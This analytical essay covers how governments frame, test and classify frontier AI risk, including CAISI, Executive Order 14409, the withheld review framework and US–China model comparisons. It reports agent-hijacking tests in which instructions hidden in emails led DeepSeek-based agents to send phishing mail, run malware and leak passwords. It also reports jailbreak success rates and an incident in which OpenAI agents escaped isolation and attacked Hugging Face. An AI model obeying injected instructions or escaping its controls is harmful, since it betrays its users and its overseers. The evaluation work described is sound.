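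The European result is well supported, since "health" shares hundreds of windows with "safety". The American result is not well supported, since "safety" appears only 26 times in the American documents. Guo and Zhang's table puts "robustness" and "reliability" in just 15 windows each, which is the number that a single use of a word produces when a 15-word window moves one word at a time. The claim that Americans think of safety as an engineering property therefore seems to depend on one or two sentences, perhaps on a single list of desirable qualities.

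Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may differ from what officials do, and that their documents cover one period. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the study is a poor guide to what American officials have meant since the renamings. Its most useful point for a diplomat is that if he proposes talks on AI "security" because "safety" sounds weak at home, his Chinese counterpart may hear the same word as before, with its associations of social stability.

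### The charge of "safety revisionism"

The critics so far worry that security will displace safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) think the damage began earlier, when AI researchers took over the word "safety". Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing the established terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones and so making it easier to put unreliable AI into military systems.

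Safety engineers begin with a particular use and a level of risk that society will tolerate. Chauncey Starr, who helped found nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure the risk and let others decide how much is acceptable. Engineers then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system meets the limit in its particular setting.

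A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target somebody else has set. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have reversed this. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, uses a safety case to help set a target. Tests of general capability also leave out the setting in which a system will be used. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they would not approve a helicopter on evidence of general flying ability.

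Capability evaluations are better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out, so a procurement officer who treats one as a safety certificate has misunderstood it. Safety Integrity Level 3, a common engineering grade, allows a safety function to fail in at most one of every 1,000 demands. To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated network. Three succeeded, which was enough to show that the model could do it, but if all ten had failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as about one in four.

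Khlaaf and Myers West are right on this point, and the people they criticise should take more care with borrowed terms. Khlaaf and Myers West have weaker evidence that the borrowing has lowered military standards. They cite a Pentagon task force on generative AI that chose to evaluate capabilities and ended with a unit for rapid experiments. That shows a military body using the methods they dislike, but not that AI safety researchers persuaded it to, or that it would otherwise have followed the older standards. Armed forces in a hurry have other reasons to skip tests. JD Vance, the US Vice President, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", which suggests that he wanted less emphasis on safety in any sense of the word.

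They also treat concern about autonomous AI as speculation that distracts from real hazards. The attack on Hugging Face has made this harder to argue than it was in 2025. But the attack also supports their position, because OpenAI's failures included poor isolation and an alert that no one acted on, which a traditional safety engineer would have looked for first.

### What security language has gained

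Someone who accepts all of this about military systems could still want to speak of security, because their aim may be to get a government to test frontier models at all. They might argue that security agencies have money, legal powers, secret information about adversaries, and political support from both parties, and that safety researchers need all of these.

The evidence is strongest for changes in access to information. A model's answer about a nerve agent is hard to judge without knowing what a competent weapons chemist would find useful, and the people who know are mostly in government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions of their models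 with the safeguards reduced or removed, which outside researchers seldom get. Developers had also cooperated with the centre under its old name, so the new name does not fully explain their cooperation.

Security language probably also helped the American centre survive. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, which it called dangerous, and an institute with "safety" in its title was an obvious target. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reports that the president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the 2025 change as the old mission under a new name, with support from both parties. In June 2026, bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) proposed to establish such a centre in law as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation", which would have kept the initials but replaced "Standards"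 with "Security".

The budgets do not support the argument that calling safety "security" brings in more money. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. But the British institute's larger budget did not come from changing its name. The government committed £100 million to its predecessor in 2023, when ministers were still talking about safety.

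The British and American institutes suggest that an institute's authority depends more on personal connections and political trust than on whether its work is called safety or security. The British institute has no power to regulate, but Transformer credits it with influence across government, through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre and through its chief technology officer, who also advises the Prime Minister on AI. The American centre has had an explicit national security mission since 2025, yet it played only a marginal role when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's models. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

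Many safety measures may not need security language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that Biden's order made developers of the largest models report their training and test results, and that drug companies and aircraft makers follow comparable rules without anyone declaring an emergency. They think a system in which the government registered and controlled every model above a certain capability probably would require securitization. A researcher who wants only the reporting rules may therefore create more urgency than she needs by using security language.

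In October 2026 the White House planned to bring three of CAISSI's senior officials under its science and cyber advisers, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported. Supporters of the closer relationship told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings the technology industry dislikes.

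## What does classification do to the evidence?

Classification can improve the evidence about dangerous AI, because testers who work in secret can use facts about weapons and foreign agencies that outside researchers don't have. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Nuclear weapons have long been the clearest example. In 2026 the Trump administration also made its benchmarking of AI models' cyber capabilities secret, stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and refused to release the framework under which the government examines new models.

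### Levels, clearances and need to know

American officials classify information by the harm they expect it could do to national security if it got out: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Before someone gets a clearance, investigators look into their finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, which can take months. Even people with a clearance may read only the classified information their work requires. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies Iranian missiles has no need to know how a model did in a cyber test, so she normally can't see the results.

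These rules are awkward for AI testing, which needs both AI engineers and weapons scientists. The engineers who know how to get the best out of a model usually work for private companies and often have no clearance, and those who are foreign citizens probably can't get one. A weapons scientist may have every clearance but no experience of getting around a model's safeguards. If the two can't talk freely, the scientist may underrate the model because she prompts it badly, or the engineer may overrate it because he mistakes fluent nonsense for weapons knowledge.

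The general rules for classification come from an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009. An official has to decide that particular information needs protection. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and they may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. That last rule would normally exempt a study of how language models learn, but not a study of how well one breaks into networks.

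### Why nuclear tests are a special case

Under the Atomic Energy Act, facts about how to design a nuclear weapon or produce the material for one are Restricted Data from the moment they exist, unless the government has released them. No official has to decide to classify them, and lawyers call such information "born secret".

In 1979 the government sued to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar material. So no higher court decided whether the rule binds someone who never had access to a secret. It is even less clear how the rule applies to a design that an AI model produces.

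Suppose a researcher without a clearance wants to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb. She can write questions from textbooks, but correct answers would show only that the model can reproduce what the textbooks contain. She needs to ask about the steps that textbooks leave out, but she doesn't know what they are. If she guesses at one and the model replies with an exact measurement, she can't tell whether it is right. A weapons designer would know, but it would be illegal for him to tell her. If the measurement is right, the government may also say that her transcript is Restricted Data, which she has no authority to hold.

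The marks are sensitive too. A model might produce ten designs, nine of which would fail, and a foreign weapons programme could waste years finding the tenth. An agency that published its marks would tell the programme which design works. This is a very good reason to keep individual answers secret, but a weaker reason to withhold a broad finding, such as that the model is no more useful than a university library.

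### What Anthropic published about its nuclear filter

In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's models in a classified setting. Anthropic has published neither the questions nor the answers.

In August 2025 Anthropic did publish a result of this work. With the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, it had built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA specialists drew up a list of warning signs that they could share with Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic used it to write artificial conversations for testing. The list let the specialists describe dangerous questions without revealing the answers.

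Anthropic reported that the classifier was about 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests. It caught roughly 95 per cent of the weapons-related queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but its value depends on how many harmless queries were tested. If there were 100, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or 30,000 in every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. Real queries from people trying to hide their purpose may also differ from the artificial ones used in the tests.

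These figures describe the filter, not the danger it was built to stop. An outsider can't tell whether the red team got alarming information from Claude or Anthropic and the NNSA were only being careful. An intelligence analyst without access to the tests could report that a safeguard exists and that its maker thinks it works, but not how much worse off the country would be without it.

### Executive Order 14409

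On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to set up "a classified benchmarking process" and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process measures the cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models and help it choose "trusted partners" who will also get them early.

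Press accounts often describe the access period as up to 30 days before public release (e.g., Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). But under the order, the period comes before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer.

The benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities. The section doesn't require anyone to test whether a model would help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, though officials could presumably do so under other powers. The assessments are secret, but officials may share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Researchers outside government can't count on seeing them, because the agencies decide when sharing is appropriate.

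The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor points out that a developer has limited ability to challenge a decision to cover its model, because the record is classified and no public standard defines a covered model. If the NSA covers one developer's model but not a rival's that the developer thinks is just as capable, the developer may not be allowed to see either model's score to compare them.

Secrecy about testing predates this order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. The public still learned some results because CAISI chose to publish them, but that changed in June.

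### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. The story, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The officials had also told CAISI to take down its May notice about testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models for the government.

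The account relies on unnamed people, who gave more than one explanation. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and some were annoyed that a new group would do work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together. Either a real worry about security or a dispute over who should do the testing could have led to the instruction.

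Removing the May notice is hard to justify on security grounds. The notice contained no test results, and anyone interested in the agreements had already had weeks to read about them. Its removal kept nothing from hostile intelligence services, but it took away a convenient official source for citizens who wanted to know which companies let the government test their models.

The stated reason for the wider halt was temporary. The framework was finished by the start of August, but the centre was still not publishing in November. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

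The same story compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. The comparison is fair for tests of whether a model follows instructions or makes dangerous mistakes. It is less fair for cyber tests, because a detailed account of how a model broke into one network might help someone break into another, whereas a crash report doesn't help anyone cause a crash. CAISI could still have published a summary score, like a car's star rating.

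### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary AI framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, while allied governments and AI safety advocates were still waiting to see the rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry also didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

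Some of the contents leaked within a day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

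If the leak is accurate, outside researchers could have made useful objections. Someone who studies loss of control would have pointed out that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test built around a model the company never meant to release. Someone who studies open models would have asked what happens when an open model catches up with a covered one. Officials may have considered both points, but critics can't help because they can't tell what was considered.

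Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The rules seem less voluntary after the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive on 12 June and the company suspended worldwide access to two of its models within ninety minutes. Developers may now think it unwise to decline an invitation from the same government.

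### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, to ask four agencies for the framework. It sued on 1 September. Its court filing, *Complaint* (2026), says the group wants the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the names of the participants and the way officials choose them, and stresses that it is not asking for the classified benchmarks.

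The lawyers quoted a White House official who told Axios that the administration would not share documents with everybody just because they were unclassified. The lawyers took this to mean that the framework was unclassified, which was a natural reading.

The government replied on 30 October that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the index of documents that came with it. Bot Mutiny is a small website, but Protect Democracy posted the letter itself, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The index lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

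| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information; internal deliberations |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

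Officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". To use the national security exemption, the government has to show that the material is properly classified. This is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. He may have been speaking loosely, only parts of the framework may be secret, or officials may have classified it afterwards. Under the 2009 order, they can classify a document after someone has requested it, but a senior official has to be involved and they must consider each document separately.

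The reasons for withholding the messages differ from the reasons for keeping a bomb design secret. Officials said the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping its customer list from competitors, and a foreign agency might want to know whose staff to bribe for early access to a model. But a bank that isn't one of the trusted partners can't find out whether the government rejected it or never considered it.

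When asked for the programme's legal authority, the government pointed only to the draft order, which it is withholding. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy's page on the case, Allen (2026) claims that the process has no legal authority "of any kind". That goes beyond the evidence, because an undisclosed authority may exist. TechRadar's headline for *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) suggests that the framework could be hiding corruption. Protect Democracy's lawyers argued more carefully that the public can't rule out favouritism without knowing how officials choose the partners. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims in the documents it reviewed.

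### The December statement on encryption

On 2 December 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement about AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers private. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* summarises it. American AI companies had recently told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that the discoveries did not present an immediate and widespread threat. They expected criminals and hostile countries to get comparable AI capabilities in time, and wanted industry to upgrade faster.

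They did not name the affected systems, and the statement gave no deadlines or technical requirements. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA gave practical advice to agencies that run national security systems. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, it listed steps for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers, and told agencies to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix at once.

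The NSA notice calls the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". This is compatible with the joint statement, which rules out only a threat that is both "immediate and widespread". There could still be an immediate threat to one rarely used system, or a weakness in a common system that takes a rare machine to exploit. But a hospital administrator who reads the joint statement will probably conclude that she has nothing to worry about yet.

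Executives who knew more also couldn't explain it. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." He said he couldn't give all the details yet. Cloudflare and about eight other companies publicly supported the government's advice. Their support is some evidence, since their engineers could judge the discoveries for themselves, although some of the companies also sell security services.

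Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that its models had found a new theoretical method of attacking the mathematics behind some encryption. The company said nobody could currently use it for a practical attack. CBS News reported that the method would need a quantum computer and would work even against post-quantum encryption. This may have been one of the discoveries the agencies had in mind, but they spoke of cryptography in current use and recommended post-quantum systems as the remedy, which suggests that they were at least partly concerned with something else.

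The December case is a good argument for temporary secrecy. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program normally tell its maker first and allow time, often 90 days, to fix it before they publish. The agencies appear to have done the same. But replacing encryption takes years, and officials in several countries are aiming for 2031. If the affected systems are widely used, the agencies will have to choose between staying silent for a very long time and disclosing before everyone is ready.

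Secrecy also does little to protect data that somebody has already stolen. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. A company that lost encrypted medical records last year can't protect them by upgrading its systems. It could warn its patients if it knew that its old system was one of the weak ones, but the agencies have not told the public which systems are weak.

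### What is worth keeping secret?

The arguments for and against secrecy vary with what officials want to withhold:

| Material | Reason to keep it secret | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers could train a model to pass; some questions reveal hazards | The ability to repeat the test |
| Correct answers and individual marks | They confirm which dangerous outputs work | The ability to check the marking |
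| Overall results | They show criminals which model is worth stealing | Knowledge of whether the danger is growing |
| Rules of the review | Developers might design models to stay just under a threshold | The ability to spot gaps or favouritism |

There are strong reasons to withhold test questions and answers. Many researchers with no interest in national security also keep their test questions private, because a model that has seen them in training will get a misleadingly high score. Intelligence sources deserve the same protection, because how an agency learned that a foreign group tried to use a model for an attack may be worth more than the fact itself.

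Classifying a model's overall results would keep little from criminals, who can usually learn which models are good at hacking by trying them or reading the developers' announcements. UK AISI published its April and May results for Claude Mythos Preview together with the test conditions. This information wouldn't help anyone hack a hospital, but it let readers check the headlines against the results.

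The British institute could publish its findings more easily because it used invented networks. The American agencies that tested Mythos reportedly used real government systems, and they could hardly publish the weaknesses they found. But they could have said how many systems they tried and where the model started. When Senator Warner repeated what he said a general had told him about that test, outsiders had no published result to compare with his version. Secrecy gives an advantage to anyone willing to describe a secret briefing in one memorable sentence, because the people best placed to correct the description usually have to keep quiet.

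Classification also keeps other scientists from repeating a test. This matters more in AI than in most fields because results depend heavily on the computing budget and on how testers phrase their instructions. A different result from a second laboratory would help the government discover a mistake in the first. If only one agency has run the test, the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

Classification also keeps information from allies. The other Five Eyes governments share many secrets with Washington, so they may know more about the American tests than most members of Congress do. Other allies have no such arrangement, and in August it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. German and Japanese hospitals run much of the same software as American ones. If Germany and Japan don't learn what a new model can do before it comes out, their hospitals will be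 easier targets, and an attack that begins there may spread to the United States.

Secrecy can also create a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems that collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats give attackers a new target. An agency that holds results for every leading model, and notes on how each one breaks into networks, would be a prime target for a foreign intelligence service.

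The strongest evidence against blanket secrecy comes from the Hugging Face attack. Protect Democracy points out that OpenAI and the outside investigators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. The public did not see everything, but other developers learned how the agents had got out and could check their own systems for the same faults. Those developers still don't know whether the government's framework tests for this kind of failure.

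### Summaries, cleared reviewers and fusion centres

The easiest remedy is an unclassified summary. After testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, an agency might report that twelve weapons specialists questioned the model for two weeks and judged that it would save a trained physicist little or no time. That sentence would not help a weapons programme much, and officials in other countries would learn far more from it than they now know about any leading model. The specialists should also report what they did not test. But readers have to trust the agency that writes the summary, which may want more money for its programme or less trouble for a favoured company.

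Outside reviewers with clearances can reduce that problem. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, has done this for nuclear weapons for decades. In 2006 it reviewed secret research on how long the plutonium cores of American warheads last. It found that most types would last at least 100 years, compared with the government's earlier estimates of about 45 to 60. The government released an unclassified summary, and the finding weakened the public case for an expensive new plutonium factory without disclosing a weapon design.

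A similar group for AI would need people who understand how to test models as well as people who understand weapons. It would also have to work quickly. Plutonium ages slowly enough for a committee to study it at length, but a year-long review of an AI model would describe one that most customers had stopped using. Members would have to let the government check their later writing for secrets, which might make them hesitate to contradict an official in public. The charter should therefore require the government to publish the group's main conclusions within a fixed time, including any that officials dislike.

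The most ambitious remedy is a threat fusion centre, where intelligence officers, laboratory staff and independent researchers would pool what they know. An intelligence officer might know that a criminal gang is trying to automate its attacks, while a laboratory has noticed a customer behaving strangely. Neither fact is alarming alone, but somebody who sees both may recognise a threat. Such a centre could provide the information about intent and opportunity that a capability evaluation leaves out.

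After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American federal and state officials set up dozens of fusion centres to share intelligence. A Senate investigation in 2012 found that much of the intelligence the centres produced was late, poor or useless. Officials had collected a great deal to share without deciding who needed what. A centre for AI would do better to start with a short list of decisions, such as which hospitals to warn when a new model comes out.

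The government already has a narrower version of a fusion centre in GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that it launched in July 2026 under Trump's order. Companies report flaws, and officials decide which are most urgent. This is useful and easier than assessing threats, because a flaw either exists or doesn't. But the White House has not named the participating companies, and the October index listed no record of the terms on which they take part. The clearinghouse also depends on the 2015 law, which legally protects companies that share information. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in 2025, and a senior official has said that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". A fusion centre that asked companies for more sensitive material, such as evidence that their own models had misbehaved, would need to offer them more dependable protection.

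## How does China enter the argument?

American officials who read about dangerous AI usually want to know what it means for the competition with China. The answers often combine four claims: that China is close behind the United States, that Chinese companies copy American models, that Chinese models are unsafe to use, and that China is racing to build superintelligence. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company might copy an American model to sell a cheap chatbot rather than to build superintelligence, and a model developed without copying might still be easy to trick.

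| Claim | Evidence it needs | What that evidence would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| China is close behind | The same tests on the best models from both countries, including tests the developers haven't seen | Whether China is trying to overtake |
| Chinese companies copy American models | Account records that lead to a particular company, and signs that it trained on the answers | How good its models would be without copying |
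| Chinese models are unsafe to use | The same attacks on comparable models from both countries | Whether anyone made them unsafe on purpose |
| China is racing for superintelligence | Stated goals, spending, control of chips, secrecy | Whether it could succeed |

Some of the claims weaken each other. A company that trains on a rival's answers can follow closely, but it can't overtake the rival by copying alone. Proof of heavy copying would therefore weaken the claim that China is close to winning, because it would make China look more dependent on American progress.

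### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the US lead over China in AI range from weeks to eight months, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI has estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the frontier. Chinese companies make many of these models, but the figure excludes any they keep closed. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks. Statements in Congress have put the lead at "months, if not now weeks".

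CAISI gives the longest estimate of China's lag. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5. The model nearly matched the best American models in mathematics, so an official concerned mainly with code-breaking could draw a different conclusion from the same report than one concerned with network attacks.

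Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 compared American and Chinese models using votes from a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Most people ask ordinary questions that both models answer well, so these votes are poor evidence of whether either model could break into a network.

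Observers don't agree on the direction of change either. In April 2026 an Associated Press report on PBS (2026) described China as narrowing the gap. CAISI's report on V4 Pro showed the gap widening, while the private Artificial Analysis index, which The Decoder compared with CAISI's report, showed it holding fairly steady. Part of this disagreement may come from the units. Suppose the best American score on some scale rises by 10 points a year and Chinese models follow exactly eight months later. The gap is then about 7 points. If both countries speed up to 15 points a year, the gap grows to 10 points, so a chart in points would show China falling further behind even though the delay is still eight months.

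CAISI also used private tests, which prevents developers from training for them but also prevents outsiders from checking them. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June, so outsiders don't know where it would place later Chinese models.

A forecast can sound much more urgent when it states how soon a Chinese laboratory could match an American model than when it states how far behind the laboratory would be. In July 2026, *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, mentioned estimates that a Chinese laboratory could be as little as four months from matching Claude Mythos. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so by the same forecast a Chinese equivalent in November would have been about seven months behind.

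A lag of "weeks" is hard to establish by any of these methods. Developers release major models every few months, so the gap can nearly close on the day of a Chinese release and widen again with the next American one.

For a cyber agency, the lag mainly measures how long it has to prepare. UK AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. A hospital needs to know when criminals will be able to download a model as good as Mythos, so whether a model is open matters more to it than the developer's nationality.

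Not all Chinese developers expect to catch up. Colville (2026) reports in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* that Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave China a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the United States within three to five years. He cited the shortage of chips and a cautious work culture. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, was more hopeful, partly because the shortage might force Chinese developers to find more efficient methods.

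### Do Chinese companies copy American models?

The accusation mostly concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Distillation doesn't require breaking into a computer or stealing a model's weights, so calling it "theft" can mislead an official about what happened and what would stop it.

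Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum on 23 April 2026 that the government had information indicating "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. He promised to share information with American companies and to explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

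The memo named no companies, and the figures in coverage of it came from American developers. Defense One (2026) noted that Anthropic had in February accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told the House select committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill OpenAI's models.

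A developer can see which accounts send unusual questions, so Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to notice a campaign, but they also compete with the companies they accused. The article in Just Security favours sanctions, yet its author acknowledges that the debate has so far depended on what the targeted companies disclosed, and that the public record doesn't show how much distillation matters to any particular Chinese laboratory. Sixteen million answers might be a large part of a model's later training or a small supplement to it. The government may know more, but outsiders can't tell from the published memo.

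Kratsios described the results more carefully than many headline writers did. Asia Times quotes him as writing that models made in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though he added that they can seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, copied models look closer to the frontier in public tests than they are, so evidence of copying is a reason to distrust the shorter estimates of the gap.

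He also linked copying to safety. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the memo argues that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. But a model trained on another model's useful answers doesn't automatically learn when to refuse, so a copy could have weak safeguards through neglect. Only training records or staff testimony would show that somebody had removed them on purpose.

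A bill in Congress might eventually produce better evidence. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved the day before the memo came out, would give the executive branch 180 days to identify who had carried out such campaigns and how. It would also require a public list of those responsible. The President could then impose sanctions but would not have to. Just Security mentions reports that the State Department acted without waiting for this process. On 24 April, according to those reports, the department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

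A commentary from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai treats the memo as a new round of technology controls, which it attributes to American unease about China's progress, especially in open models. That unease may well be part of the motive, but it doesn't rebut the accusation, since a government can have a commercial reason for complaining about something that really happened.

### Are Chinese models unsafe to use?

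CAISI published its main study of this in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

In the hijacking tests, the models worked as agents, and attackers tried to divert them from the user's task with malicious instructions, such as one hidden in an email the agent has to read. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. A buyer would also need the underlying rates, because the same ratio could mean that the American agents obeyed 1% of malicious instructions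 and DeepSeek's 12%, or 5% and 60%.

The jailbreaking result is easier to interpret. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. UK AISI has since found a similar weakness. Its testers could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards simply by asking again, according to ASPI.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak. The comparison with American models is less straightforward, because three of the four in the study are closed, which lets their developers add filters and watch for abuse. Anyone who downloads an open model, whichever country it came from, can run it without such checks and train it to stop refusing. The fairest American comparison is gpt-oss, because it is also open. The difference between 94 and 8 per cent may not matter much to a criminal willing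 to retrain a model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick claimed more than the tests showed. In NIST's announcement, he said that American AI "dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, which is no basis for judging Chinese AI, let alone all foreign AI. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study Chinese models and publish the results.

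The same study found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But by spring 2026, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests, The Decoder reported. An official who repeats a finding about "Chinese models" should name the model and give the date.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is a serious fault in a model used to write news or teach history, but it matters less in one used to sort invoices. Safety researchers have also used censoredviews to study how to detect when a model is withholding information. Colville describes a study in which researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind tested ways of extracting what Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 knew about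 censored political subjects.

Evidence about other Chinese companies mainly concerns what they disclose. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 of the models had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those 31 had one at or before launch. The companies could have tested the others privately. The 3.6% figure also gives a minor variant the same weight as a company's most powerful model, and a comparison with American developers would require the same count for them.

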